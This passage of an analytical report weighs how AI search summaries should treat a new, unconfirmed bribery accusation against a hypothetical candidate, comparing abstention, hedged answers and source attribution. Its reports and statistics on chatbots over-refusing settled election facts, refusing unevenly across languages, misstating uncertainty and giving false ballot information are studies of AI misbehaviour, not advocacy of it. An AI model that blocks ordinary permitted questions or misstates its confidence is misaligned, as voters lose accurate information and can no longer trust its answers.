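Even election officials have had to wait for corrections. In the summer of 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok gave voters false information about ballot deadlines and repeated it for more than a week before the company corrected it, according to the Brennan Center. The officials could show what the deadlines were, but Holt would have no such proof on the night of the video. Even an employee who read her complaint within minutes would need a rule for deciding whether to change the summary.

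## The case for giving no summary

The simplest rule for the night of the video is to show no AI search summary about the accusation against Ana Holt. The search engine would return its ordinary links, and voters would decide which pages to believe.

Twelve hours after the video appeared, none of the ten pages establishes whether Holt took a bribe, and a search company has no reporters to find out. Anything it writes about the accusation depends on pages whose accuracy it can't judge. A link at least shows which site published the material, whereas a summary restates it in the company's own words, above everything else on the page.

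Mistakes are also harder to undo in an election, because someone who votes after reading a false summary can't take the vote back. A voter who gets no summary can still read the pages in the search results or search again later.

The Talarico case supports this argument. A voter given only links to the pages that Google's AI Overview cited would not have found the false accusation in any of them.

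Giving no summary also makes manipulation less rewarding. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that campaigns now consider how to format their material so that AI models will use it. If no model writes about a new accusation, an attacker who formats material this way can gain at most a place in the list of links.

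In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots during the 2024 European and American elections and came to favor refusals. They argue that companies should block answers on critical topics unless they have another effective safeguard, because language models make errors and nobody checks the text before it appears.

### What a company can withhold

The broadest form of abstention covers every election question, as Google's policy for Gemini did in 2024. It blocks questions about polling hours as well as questions about bribes. A narrower rule would block only questions that name a candidate. Voters could then learn how to register but would get no summary of Holt's career or her position on taxes.

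The narrowest rule withholds summaries only of new accusations. On the night of the video, a voter could still get a summary of Holt's voting record, but not one about the alleged bribe. This rule fits the argument best, since the company withholds only what it can't check. It is also the hardest to build, because the software has to recognize that a claim is both new and unconfirmed.

Companies also have to choose what to show in place of a summary. A chatbot usually gives a fixed refusal. Fortune (2024) reported that Gemini's refusal on Election Day 2024 began, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now". A search engine can leave out the summary, and many people won't notice it's missing.

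### How the software decides to withhold an answer

A topic classifier is software that sorts questions by subject and blocks some of them. Stanusch and colleagues found signs of one in the code of Copilot's web page. It appeared in May 2024 and replaced the model's answer with a fixed message. To find what triggered it, they changed single terms in otherwise identical questions. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91% of the questions with terms for the American election but 71.8% of those with terms for the European one.

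Classifiers can block too much or too little. In July 2024 Gemini would not answer questions about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and Google said it was "responding as intended" under its election policy, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. On the other hand, "Did Ana Holt take a bribe?" doesn't mention an election, so a classifier without data showing that she is a candidate may let it through.

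A list of candidates would solve that problem, and a company could publish it for anyone to check. But people share names with each other and with places. In 2024 Google's panel on where to vote appeared for some searches that named Kamala Harris, because Harris is also a county in Texas. ChatGPT's filter on "Brian Hood" blocked answers about everyone with that name. A list would also miss searches in which a voter misspells "Holt" or calls her "the woman running against" her opponent.

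A date window applies the restriction for a set period before the vote. It is easy to announce and hard to dispute, but attackers can plan around it. A 72-hour window, like the one in Brazil's rules, would have missed the Talarico video, which appeared two weeks before election day.

A measure of source quality comes closest to the reason for abstaining. The software checks whether the retrieved pages are good enough to support an answer, and shows no summary if they aren't. This check could fail for Holt if the software counted the reposts as separate sources. Even good pages don't guarantee a good summary. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them.

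### Google's restrictions from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict Gemini's answers to election questions. Gemini then declined to give results for elections in any country. The Decoder reported in 2024 that neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would answer when asked who had won the 2020 American presidential election.

In August 2024 Google extended the restrictions to several other products, including AI Overviews. It explained that people depend on Google for current information about candidates, voting and results, and that "this new technology can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". This is close to the argument for withholding a summary about Holt, although Google also applied it to settled facts.

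*AI and Elections*, a paper from the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, records how ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews responded to common voter questions in late 2025 and again in January and February 2026. Around February 2, partway through the second round of questions, Google began replacing its written answers with a list of links and one line: "Here are top web results for exploring this topic."

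Until then, Google's answers in a private browser window had averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links. The new answers had nine words and averaged 9.6 links. Written summaries returned on February 10 to 12 and on February 19 before disappearing again. In spot checks, questions on other subjects still got summaries on days when election questions got only links.

States United considers the change harmful. Google's written answers had mentioned the state's official election website 55.6% of the time, while the lists of links included no recommendation of it. The lists still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, so this comparison overstates the loss, but voters had to work out which of nine or ten links was the official one.

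The stronger criticism is that Google withdrew answers that had become reliable. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of its responses contained a factual error. In the second round the researchers found none, although they tested only three states. A company that can correctly answer a question about registration has little reason to withhold the answer. None of the questions concerned accusations against candidates, so the study doesn't show whether links are better for voters in a case like Holt's.

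The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed. Its answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making search more profitable, and States United treats the mention of profit as an admission. The answer is weak evidence, because a language model has no inside information about its company's decisions.

By the fall, Google had partly returned to giving answers by adding its election tools to AI Mode and AI Overviews, but Richardson did not say which questions Google would still leave unanswered.

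### AI Mode and the 2020 election

On October 27, 2026, a week before the midterms, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot of Google's AI declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was up for reelection. Her next race is in 2028. Minutes later, the same user posted another screenshot, in which the AI would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Both answers came from AI Mode, according to *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026).

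Other people tested AI Mode on Wednesday, including the writer Charles C. Mann, who asked about 2020 and 2024 within about a minute, in questions that differed by a single digit. AI Mode answered that Trump had won in 2024 but referred Mann to official documents for 2020. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reported that AI Mode also named Trump as the winner in 2016. Follow-up questions brought more referrals to official archives, according to The A.V. Club's *Google's AI declines to say who won 2020 presidential election*.

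Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that AI Mode did not name the winner, while on the same day Google's Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals.

The answer also depended on where the question seemed to come from. Molloy reports that the technology site Ars Technica got direct answers from AI Mode when the site routed its connection through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. A Fast Company journalist in Britain got the answer that Biden had won until she made her connection appear American.

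Google replied on Bluesky shortly after 1 p.m. on Wednesday that this "isn't the most helpful response on Search". It later blamed a "technical gap". Google said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. The check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. By 6:35 that evening, AI Mode was naming Biden again when Molloy tried it.

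The explanation is plausible because Murkowski last ran in 2022, so a failure affecting that year's Senate races would also account for the first screenshot. But the explanation doesn't account for why the answers changed at the border, unless Google runs the check only for American users, which it has not said. Molloy guesses that AI Mode gave a referral when it could not complete the check, but notes that nobody outside Google can confirm this.

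If that guess is right, the same design would work well for Holt, because the software would look for confirmation of the bribe, find none and withhold the answer. But it apparently treated a broken check the same as a lack of evidence. A company could record the two separately and alert an engineer whenever a check fails on something as well documented as a presidential election. It could also exempt certified results from the restriction. Supporters of abstention can accept both changes without weakening their argument, which concerns claims that nobody can yet check.

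### Uneven refusals

Even a sensible rule is unfair if it applies to some voters and candidates but not others. Stanusch and colleagues asked Copilot 100 questions about the 2024 elections in ten languages, each one twice. They also tried a smaller set of questions on Gemini and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT blocked very few of them.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a 2026 study of political bias in language models, found similar gaps with questions from Swiss referendums. It also varied how much context each question included.

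| Product | Questions about | Language and wording | Share refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | EU and US elections, 2024 | Five languages combined | 98% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| Copilot | EU election, 2024 | English | 93% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| Copilot | EU election, 2024 | Greek | 23% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| Copilot | US election, 2024 | English | 96% | Stanusch and colleagues |
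| Copilot | US election, 2024 | German | 20% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| Gemini | Swiss referendums | German, brief | 98% | *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* |
| Gemini | Swiss referendums | German, full context | 13% | *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* |
| Grok | Swiss referendums | French, longer versions | 50–73% | *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* |
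| Grok | Swiss referendums | German, longer versions | 22–27% | *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* |

A Greek speaker in 2024 was therefore far more likely than an English speaker to get an answer from Copilot, along with any errors in it. In the IFPG study, by contrast, the same voting questions went unanswered more often in Spanish than in English.

In the Swiss study, adding context cut Gemini's refusals from 98% to 13%. This is a particular problem for rules about accusations, because a voter who pastes in a post about Holt might get an answer that a voter who asks a short question would not.

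Candidates may get uneven treatment too. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). Some refusals in that study were statements that the model had no information about the person. Questions about a little-known candidate like Holt could therefore go unanswered more often than questions about a famous senator, even if nobody intended it.

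Stanusch and colleagues respond that companies should apply their restrictions consistently. Gemini's 98% blocking rate suggests that they can, but Gemini reached it by blocking almost everything. When the researchers retested Copilot in four languages three months later, the gaps between languages had narrowed, mainly because Microsoft was blocking less. The rate for English had fallen from 90% to 30%, and the others were also at roughly 30%. No audit has yet shown that a company can withhold answers only about new accusations and do so equally well in every language.

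### When silence looks partisan

Trump has long claimed that the 2020 election was rigged, and courts have repeatedly rejected the claim. When AI Mode named the winners of the 2016 and 2024 elections but not the 2020 winner, many people assumed that Google was trying to please him. The climate writer Zeke Hausfather accused the company of deliberately blocking the answer. Molloy noted, without making that accusation, that Google had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and that YouTube had paid $24.5 million to settle his lawsuit.

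A similar dispute arose a year earlier. The Independent searched for "is trump in cognitive decline" and got a message that no AI Overview was available, while the same search about Biden produced a summary. Lubin reports in *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches* that Google said its systems determine automatically when to show a summary and are "not always 100 percent consistent". The Verge had received the same message for a search about Trump and dementia, but The Independent did not when it tried those words.

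Republicans have also had reasons for suspicion. In 2024, Google's autocomplete did not suggest searches about the attempt on Trump's life. PolitiFact reported that Google said its protections around political violence were out of date. Autocomplete is not an AI summary, but people interpreted the omission in much the same way.

A company could reduce suspicion by publishing its rule, applying it to every candidate and showing the same notice each time. Outsiders could then check whether it followed the rule. Random errors would still raise suspicion. Suppose a filter catches 90% of searches about new accusations and misses the rest at random. If two rivals each face an accusation and a voter searches once for each, there is an 18% chance that only one of them gets a summary. Across dozens of close races, some voters would very likely see this happen and share screenshots of it.

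Gemini's refusal to discuss any election in 2024 was less open to accusations of bias because it treated everyone alike. A narrower rule withholds less from voters but leaves more room for such accusations.

### What voters do without a summary

Abstention relies on voters reading the links. Some evidence suggests they read more of them when no summary appears. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. If removing a summary fully reversed this effect, clicks would increase by about 60%.

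But people seldom click a result even when there is no summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of users and found that they clicked a result in only 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. The study covers searches of all kinds, and someone worried about a candidate may read more carefully. Still, many voters who search for Holt would probably see only titles and snippets, and six of the ten results would be reposts of the video.

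This is the most serious practical objection to showing links alone. The search company avoids making the accusation itself, but its results page may still give voters the impression that Holt took a bribe. Shortening a headline can also remove its attribution, as happened after the Sutherland Springs shooting. Supporters of abstention can reply that the company should group the reposts and place Holt's response beside them. That would help, but it requires the same judgment about sources that abstention was meant to avoid.

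Refusals also annoy people. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants each rate 18 responses from an AI system. The responses included correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were happiest with correct answers, and they preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognized that the false ones were less accurate.

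Giving a reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. That favors a rule that limits refusals to a few cases and explains each one. The experiment excluded political questions and measured satisfaction rather than what people did next, so it can't show whether a voter who gets no answer about Holt gives up, reads a newspaper or opens the video. The results do show why a company that judges its product by user satisfaction would be reluctant to withhold an answer.

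### Accusations that turn out to be true

If Holt did take the bribe, withholding the summary helps her. Voters have a right to know about corruption before they vote, and the information matters most to them in the last days of a campaign. But withholding a summary removes nothing from the web. If a local reporter finds bank records, the story can appear among the links at once, and the company can allow a summary as soon as it has reliable information to summarize.

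The restriction has to end quickly, both when reporters clear a candidate and when they confirm an accusation. If a search engine had kept showing only links for a week after the first fact-checks of the fake Talarico videos, it would have withheld a summary saying they were fake, which could have helped him. A restriction with a fixed end date would have this problem, but one tied to source quality could end within minutes of the first good report, if the software recognized it.

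### The answer about Ana Holt

A voter who asks "Did Ana Holt take a bribe?" twelve hours after the video would see no generated text about the accusation. The search engine could show a notice above the links: "We don't write AI summaries about new, unconfirmed claims concerning candidates. Here are the web results." The notice would use the same wording for every candidate in the same position and link to the published rule.

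The notice should not appear when someone types only "Ana Holt", because it would alert people to an accusation they may not have heard of. For that search, the company could summarize her career from older, reliable pages and leave out the video, or show only links. Questions about her voting record or the date of the election would get normal answers. The restriction would end once a reliable page confirmed or refuted the bribery accusation, and someone at the company would have to watch for that page through the weekend.

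## The case for reporting the claim with a warning

The notice that replaces a summary already tells voters that the accusation against Ana Holt is new and unconfirmed. Supporters of a warning would put that information into an answer, which would say that someone has accused Holt of taking a bribe and that no reliable source has confirmed it.

Supporters of reporting the claim with a warning argue that omitting it comes too late to protect the candidate. Someone who asks "Did Ana Holt take a bribe?" has almost certainly heard the accusation and wants to know whether to believe it. The truthful answer is that there is no good evidence either way. Voters who get only links have to work that out themselves, although the summary could include it in one sentence.

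Accusations can spread widely without a search engine's help. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president the year before, wrote on Facebook that a "death panel" under Barack Obama would decide who was worthy of health care. This was false, but within a week 86% of Americans had heard it, according to *Rumors and Health Care Reform*. Palin was nationally famous, though, and far fewer voters might hear the claim about Holt.

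Whether a warning helps a candidate depends heavily on how many of its readers have already heard the accusation. Suppose Holt is innocent, and a warning raises her rating by two points out of 100 among voters who know about the accusation but lowers it by five points among those who don't. The warning then helps her only if more than 71% of its readers already knew. Nearly everyone who asks about the bribe would know. Among people who type only "Ana Holt", the share could be much lower, so the case for showing them a warning is far weaker.

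A warning also serves voters better than silence if Holt did take the bribe, because they learn that the question is open and can look for news before they vote. It may suit the company too. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred even false answers to refusals, so an uncertain answer would probably annoy fewer people than no answer.

### Four kinds of hedge

Adding a word such as "reportedly" is the least informative way to mark a claim about Holt as uncertain. "Ana Holt reportedly took a bribe" still reads as a statement that she took one. Readers can't tell from the word whether the source is a newspaper with bank records or an anonymous account, and it gives the company little protection in court.

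A summary can instead state what is missing, for example "We found no news report that confirms this." Voters can check that statement, and they know what kind of report would change the answer. This wording is safer than "No news organization has confirmed this," which can't be established from ten pages. It would also be wrong to add that no journalist had looked into the accusation. When Lead Stories found no news coverage of the fake James Talarico videos, its own staff were already investigating them.

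A numerical probability, such as "There is a 20% chance that Holt took a bribe", looks the most precise but is the hardest to justify. The company would need a record of many similar accusations and how often they proved true. Even then, the number would describe accusations of that type, but voters would probably read it as a finding about Holt.

The label "AI can make mistakes" is about the product. It appears below both a correct list of polling hours and a false accusation, so a voter learns nothing from it about the bribe. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a June 2026 research review found such labels may be a weak safeguard for chatbots that organizations offer as advisers.

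### What makes a hedge calibrated

A hedge is calibrated if claims that get the same wording prove true equally often. Suppose a search company reviews 100 accusations that its summaries called "unconfirmed" during the last election. Fifty came from anonymous accounts, and five of those proved true. The other fifty came from single newspaper stories that cited documents, and forty of those proved true. Overall, 45% of the accusations proved true, but the summaries used the same word for a group that was true 10% of the time and a group that was true 80% of the time.

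The company could fix this by using two wordings. Claims from anonymous accounts would get "We found no news report that confirms this", and the others would get "One newspaper has reported this, citing documents, but we found no other confirmation." It should then check that claims with the same wording prove true about equally often for both parties and in every language. If 30% of accusations against Democrats with the first wording proved true, but only 5% of those against Republicans did, the shared wording would make the two sets of accusations seem closer in reliability than they were.

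Fifty claims is a small sample, so with five true, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Some accusations are also never settled. If twenty of the other forty-five remained open, the share of the fifty that was true could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Language models can, to some extent, match the confidence of their wording to their accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) prompted the models Qwen and Llama to answer factual questions with the information they had, and grouped their statements by the hedge used in each.

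| Wording the model used | Qwen, share correct | Llama, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The order is right for both models, which is an improvement on the systems that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found to systematically misrepresent their uncertainty. But Qwen would have misled a reader who took "likely" to mean "more likely than not". "Likely" also meant something different in each model's answers, and 67% of Qwen's answers had no hedge. A company could require fixed phrases whose meaning it has tested. It could start with the hedging phrases collected in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which gives the level of confidence that people read into each.

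Those factual questions had known answers. In Holt's case, a model's confidence is a poor guide, because six pages repeating the accusation could make the model more confident without adding evidence. The wording should depend on who has confirmed the claim.

### How readers respond to uncertain answers

The experiment closest to an AI search summary supports hedging. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with its answers less often and answered more questions correctly. They still accepted some of its wrong answers, but fewer. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. This is a reason to prefer "We found no news report" to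 "It is unclear whether", although the experiment did not test claims about politicians.

The strength of the warning's wording matters too. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people's confidence in an answer rose as its opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, even when they were no more accurate. A summary that warned voters about the accusation and then spent three paragraphs describing the video could weaken its warning.

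Hedging only false statements can make people less likely to accept them without making people distrust true ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a task with an AI partner and rated what it told them. When the researchers hedged only the statements they knew were wrong, acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. But people still accepted a third of the errors, and a search company doesn't know in advance which accusations are false.

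It is less clear whether a warning makes people check the claim. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which cues such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify the information themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, instead found that when the AI showed how uncertain it was about each relation it stated, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's own assessment. Marking individual words or parts of words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, and a single uncertainty signal for the whole answer made them less confident in their own conclusions.

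A voter who reads that no news report confirms an accusation may think someone has checked it. That impression would be harmless if it lasted only an hour or two, but the voter might not search again before election day.

### Damage to the candidate's image

Most of these experiments test whether people accept an answer, but a voter can accept that the accusation against Holt is unproven and still think less of her.

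In the classic study on this, *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues, 1981), students rated invented political candidates after reading headlines about them. One headline was a direct accusation, "Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia". Others were questions, such as whether Karen Downing was associated with a fraudulent charity, or denials, such as "Andrew Winters Not Connected to Bank Embezzlement". A neutral headline reported that a candidate had arrived in the city. The question did almost as much damage as the direct accusation, and even the denial left a somewhat worse impression than the neutral headline. Questions also did damage when they came from a newspaper with a poor reputation.

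*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) offers the explanation that people normally assume someone who asks a leading question has a reason to, so they treat the question as evidence. Voters may reason the same way about a search engine and assume that it would not mention a bribe unless the story had some basis. They are less likely to assume this if they asked about the bribe themselves, but quite likely to if they searched only for Holt's name and the warning appeared in the answer.

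The students knew nothing about these candidates except a headline, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for a famous senator. But many candidates for local office are almost as unknown to their voters.

Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, tested the word "allegedly" and similar expressions. Participants in Germany saw photographs of strangers and heard a sentence about each one. Some sentences stated a misdeed as fact, such as "He bullied his apprentice", while others marked it as hearsay. In the first experiment, 32 participants rated how likable each person was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.38 for people described neutrally, 1.82 after a stated misdeed and 1.84 after an alleged one. When asked to judge the same people as negative or neutral, participants chose "negative" for 95% of the stated misdeeds and 93%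 of the alleged ones.

Readers did notice the hedges. A separate group rated the hearsay at 5.70 out of 11 for trustworthiness, compared with 6.65 for the same misdeeds stated as fact. In a second experiment, the same 24 people did both tasks. They trusted the hearsay less than the statements of fact but judged its targets just as harshly.

The samples were small and mostly young women, and participants heard each sentence several times. The researchers also told them to judge people by what they had learned, which may have encouraged them to ignore the hedge. The results give us reason to doubt that "reportedly" works as a warning, but all the hedges were vague, so we can learn little from them about a sentence that explains what evidence is missing.

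Even a full refutation leaves some damage. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) had Americans read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct and a later post refuted the accusation, some were accused without a refutation, and others were never accused. Participants rated candidates with refuted accusations lower than candidates who had never been accused. The effect size, d, is the average difference in ratings divided by how much that difference varied between participants. It was −0.56 among 437 participants in the first experiment and −0.50 among 517 in the second. It was −0.27 both about half an hour later and two days later. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings, because they also occurred when participants remembered exactly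 which posts they had seen.

The refutations still undid most of the damage. Compared with the ratings participants gave before reading any posts, an unrefuted accusation lowered a candidate's rating by a d of about 1.3, and a refuted one by slightly less than 0.4. A warning that nobody has confirmed the accusation is weaker than a refutation, so an accusation with such a warning would probably lower the rating by an amount between those two figures.

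Both sides can use these results, because a warning should help Holt with voters who have already seen the video but introduces the accusation to those who haven't, and even a later fact-check won't fully undo its effect. None of these experiments compared a warning with no answer among people who already knew of the accusation, the comparison that matters most for a voter who asks about the bribe.

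Party loyalty may limit the harm to the election result. *Electoral Consequences of Political Rumors* (Weeks and Garrett, 2014), based on a telephone survey of 600 people after the 2008 presidential election, found that people more readily believed negative rumors about the other party's candidate. The voters most likely to disregard a warning about Holt are therefore mostly people who wouldn't have voted for her anyway. This doesn't apply in a primary, where all the candidates belong to one party.

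### Hearing the accusation again

An answer with a warning still repeats the accusation, and people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. For headlines, the effect was only 0.17.

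The illusory truth effect can last at least a month. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read a set of statements, and found the effect each time. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw some statements as many as 27 times. Their ratings of the statements' truth kept rising, but the largest increase came with the second encounter. A voter who has watched the video once would encounter the claim for the second time in the summary.

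General warnings do little to stop repetition from making claims seem true. The effect of repetition was 0.34 in studies that told participants beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 in studies that didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant after Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. This is further evidence against relying on a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes".

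Cues about a particular statement worked better. Qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" reduced the effect by 0.57, although only seven effect sizes support that figure. Labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute a statement, made no reliable difference. But these cues indicated that a statement was false or improbable, which a truthful summary about Holt can't do, so "We found no confirmation" should reduce the effect by less.

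Another finding in the review favors the warning. Repetition had less influence (0.10 compared with 0.47) when people had judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it than when they had only read or heard it. A voter who asks whether Holt took a bribe is already making that judgment, and a clear warning could encourage it. The protection seems to wear off after about two days, so it could help on the night before an election, but less so when an accusation appears two weeks earlier, as the one against Talarico did.

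### Warnings on established facts

A company that hedged every claim to avoid mistakes would mislead voters in the opposite direction, by making established facts seem doubtful. If a court has convicted a candidate of fraud, "allegedly committed fraud" wrongly implies that the charge is still unproven. Claude's answer about voter fraud in Georgia was a similar mistake.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* also shows how much harm this error can do. In one version of the experiment, the AI's own uncertainty determined which statements were hedged. Of the 42 hedged statements, 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. Acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, a drop small enough to be chance. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, and readers may have assumed that anything without a warning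 was safe.

Such mistakes could outnumber useful warnings, because most questions about candidates concern established facts. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions are about new accusations. If the software adds a warning to 90% of these, or 45, and mistakenly adds one to 5% of the other 950, or about 48, more than half of the warnings would be wrong, and voters would have good reason to start ignoring them.

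The company can reduce this risk by limiting warnings to accusations and exempting anything that a court judgment, certified election result or other official record settles. The software would still have to find the record and match it to the right person.

### The answer about Ana Holt

A weak version of the answer would read: "Ana Holt reportedly took a bribe, though this remains unverified. AI can make mistakes."

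A good summary would read: "We don't know whether Ana Holt took a bribe. A video posted this morning accuses her of it. As of 9 p.m., we found no news report, court record or official statement that confirms or refutes the accusation."

The weak version opens with the accusation and puts the warning after it. If a phone screen cuts the text off after the first few words, the voter sees only "Ana Holt reportedly took a bribe". The strong version opens with the uncertainty, so a voter who reads only the first sentence still learns that the accusation is unverified. That sentence also puts Holt's name next to the word "bribe", and research on innuendo suggests that this alone could hurt her, so the answer should appear only when someone asks about the accusation.

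The strong version also names the missing evidence, so voters can judge how much is missing. The general label "unverified" adds nothing to either version. It could mean that reporters are waiting for one last document or that nobody has found anything.

Leaving out the alleged amount and the details of the video keeps the answer short and avoids making the story more vivid. The company should also be careful about adding links to make the answer look thorough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled studies show citations can increase trust even when the support is weak, so six links to reposts might lead more voters to believe the claim than the warning would lead to doubt it.

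The answer includes a time because the evidence can change overnight. If a local newspaper publishes Holt's bank records at 7 a.m., an answer written at 9 p.m. the night before becomes misleading, and the company has to replace it before people leave for the polls.

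## The case for naming who said it and showing the source

Voters who read a warning learn that a video accuses Ana Holt of taking a bribe and that no reliable source has confirmed it, but not who posted the video, who has repeated the accusation or how Holt has replied. Supporters of attribution would put those facts in the answer and link each one to the page it came from.

Supporters' best argument is that an answer attributing the claim to its source can be accurate tonight, whatever reporters later find. "An anonymous X account accused Holt of taking a bribe, and her campaign denies it" will still be true whether bank records clear her or show she took the money. A search company can't find out tonight whether Holt took a bribe, but its software can identify which account posted the video, when, and what her campaign wrote in response.

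Attribution also helps voters judge a claim by its source. Most people understand that an opponent wants to win and that an anonymous account has little to lose by lying. If a newspaper publishes Holt's bank records tomorrow, the same rule will produce a very different summary, one that names the newspaper and its documents.

All of this depends on accurate attribution, which the impostor in the fake James Talarico videos would have made difficult. A summary should name the account that posted a video, and name the person who appears in it only if someone has established who that is.

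### Quoting instead of paraphrasing

Exact quotation prevents small changes like the one from "a contractor" to "that contractor" in Holt's denial. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a system that follows every claim with the name of a source document and a word-for-word passage from it. In one version, the model is only instructed to do this and may fail to. In another, software prevents the model from altering a quotation by requiring each new word to continue a passage in the source.

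*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) uses a simpler check. The model copies a quotation, ordinary software searches the source for it, and the system discards the claim if there is no close match.

An exact quotation can still mislead. If Holt's campaign writes "Nobody has shown that Ana Holt took a bribe", a system could quote only the last five words and make the campaign appear to say that she took one. A system should therefore quote whole sentences where it can, and always name the speaker.

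### Choosing the passages first

*LAQuer* (2025) outlines a method that selects evidence before writing the answer, whereas many systems write the answer and then look for pages to cite. The model highlights relevant passages in the sources, groups them by the sentence they will support, and writes each sentence from its own group. For Holt, one group might contain the text of the X post and another her campaign's denial. The local news story wouldn't be used in either sentence because it doesn't mention the bribe.

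Guan's system splits every page into single claims, attaches a quotation to each, and merges claims that mean the same thing. It then writes the summary from a selection of these claims and ends each sentence with markers that lead back to the quotations. This guarantees that every sentence leads to a source passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence. A version that added citations after writing had only slightly lower citation precision (79% instead of 84%), but it left 11% of the sentences without a citation.

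The system also handles disagreement better. In a test on 245 news stories, it presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 18% for a model that wrote its summary in a single step and usually gave just one version. A voter who asks about Holt needs both the accusation and the denial. But Guan's system attributed the two sides to their sources with only 73% accuracy, and a summary that swapped Holt's words with her opponent's would be worse than no summary.

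The system treats a claim as more important if it appears in many documents, which would be dangerous in Holt's case because six reposts would push the accusation toward the top of the summary. The method also costs about eight times as much as writing in one step and adds 65 seconds per summary. Few voters would wait that long, so a search company would have to prepare answers in advance to questions that many people were asking.

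### Checking each sentence with a second model

A second model can compare each finished sentence with the page it cites. *VeriCite* (2025) drafts an answer with citations, has a model judge each cited passage, and then combines the statements that remain. Guan's checker tests whether the cited passages support the sentence as a whole and whether they support each separate fact in it. The second test would catch an invented $40,000 in a sentence that otherwise matched its source. The system tries to repair a sentence that fails and drops it if the repair doesn't work. Human reviewers judged 89% of the system's claims fully supported, compared with 68% for the model that wrote in one step.

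But like Microsoft's test for ungrounded content, such a checker could approve "Holt took a bribe", because six pages contain the claim. The check is useful only if the system treats the speaker as part of the claim. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) makes this point about business news, where removing a phrase such as "management attributed" can make a journalist appear to endorse a company's explanation. In Holt's case, the system should store "An X account said that Holt took a bribe", and the checker should reject any version that leaves out the X account.

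### Tracing copies to one origin

Ten articles can easily share one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copying it identified came from news agencies, syndication, and newspapers with the same owner.

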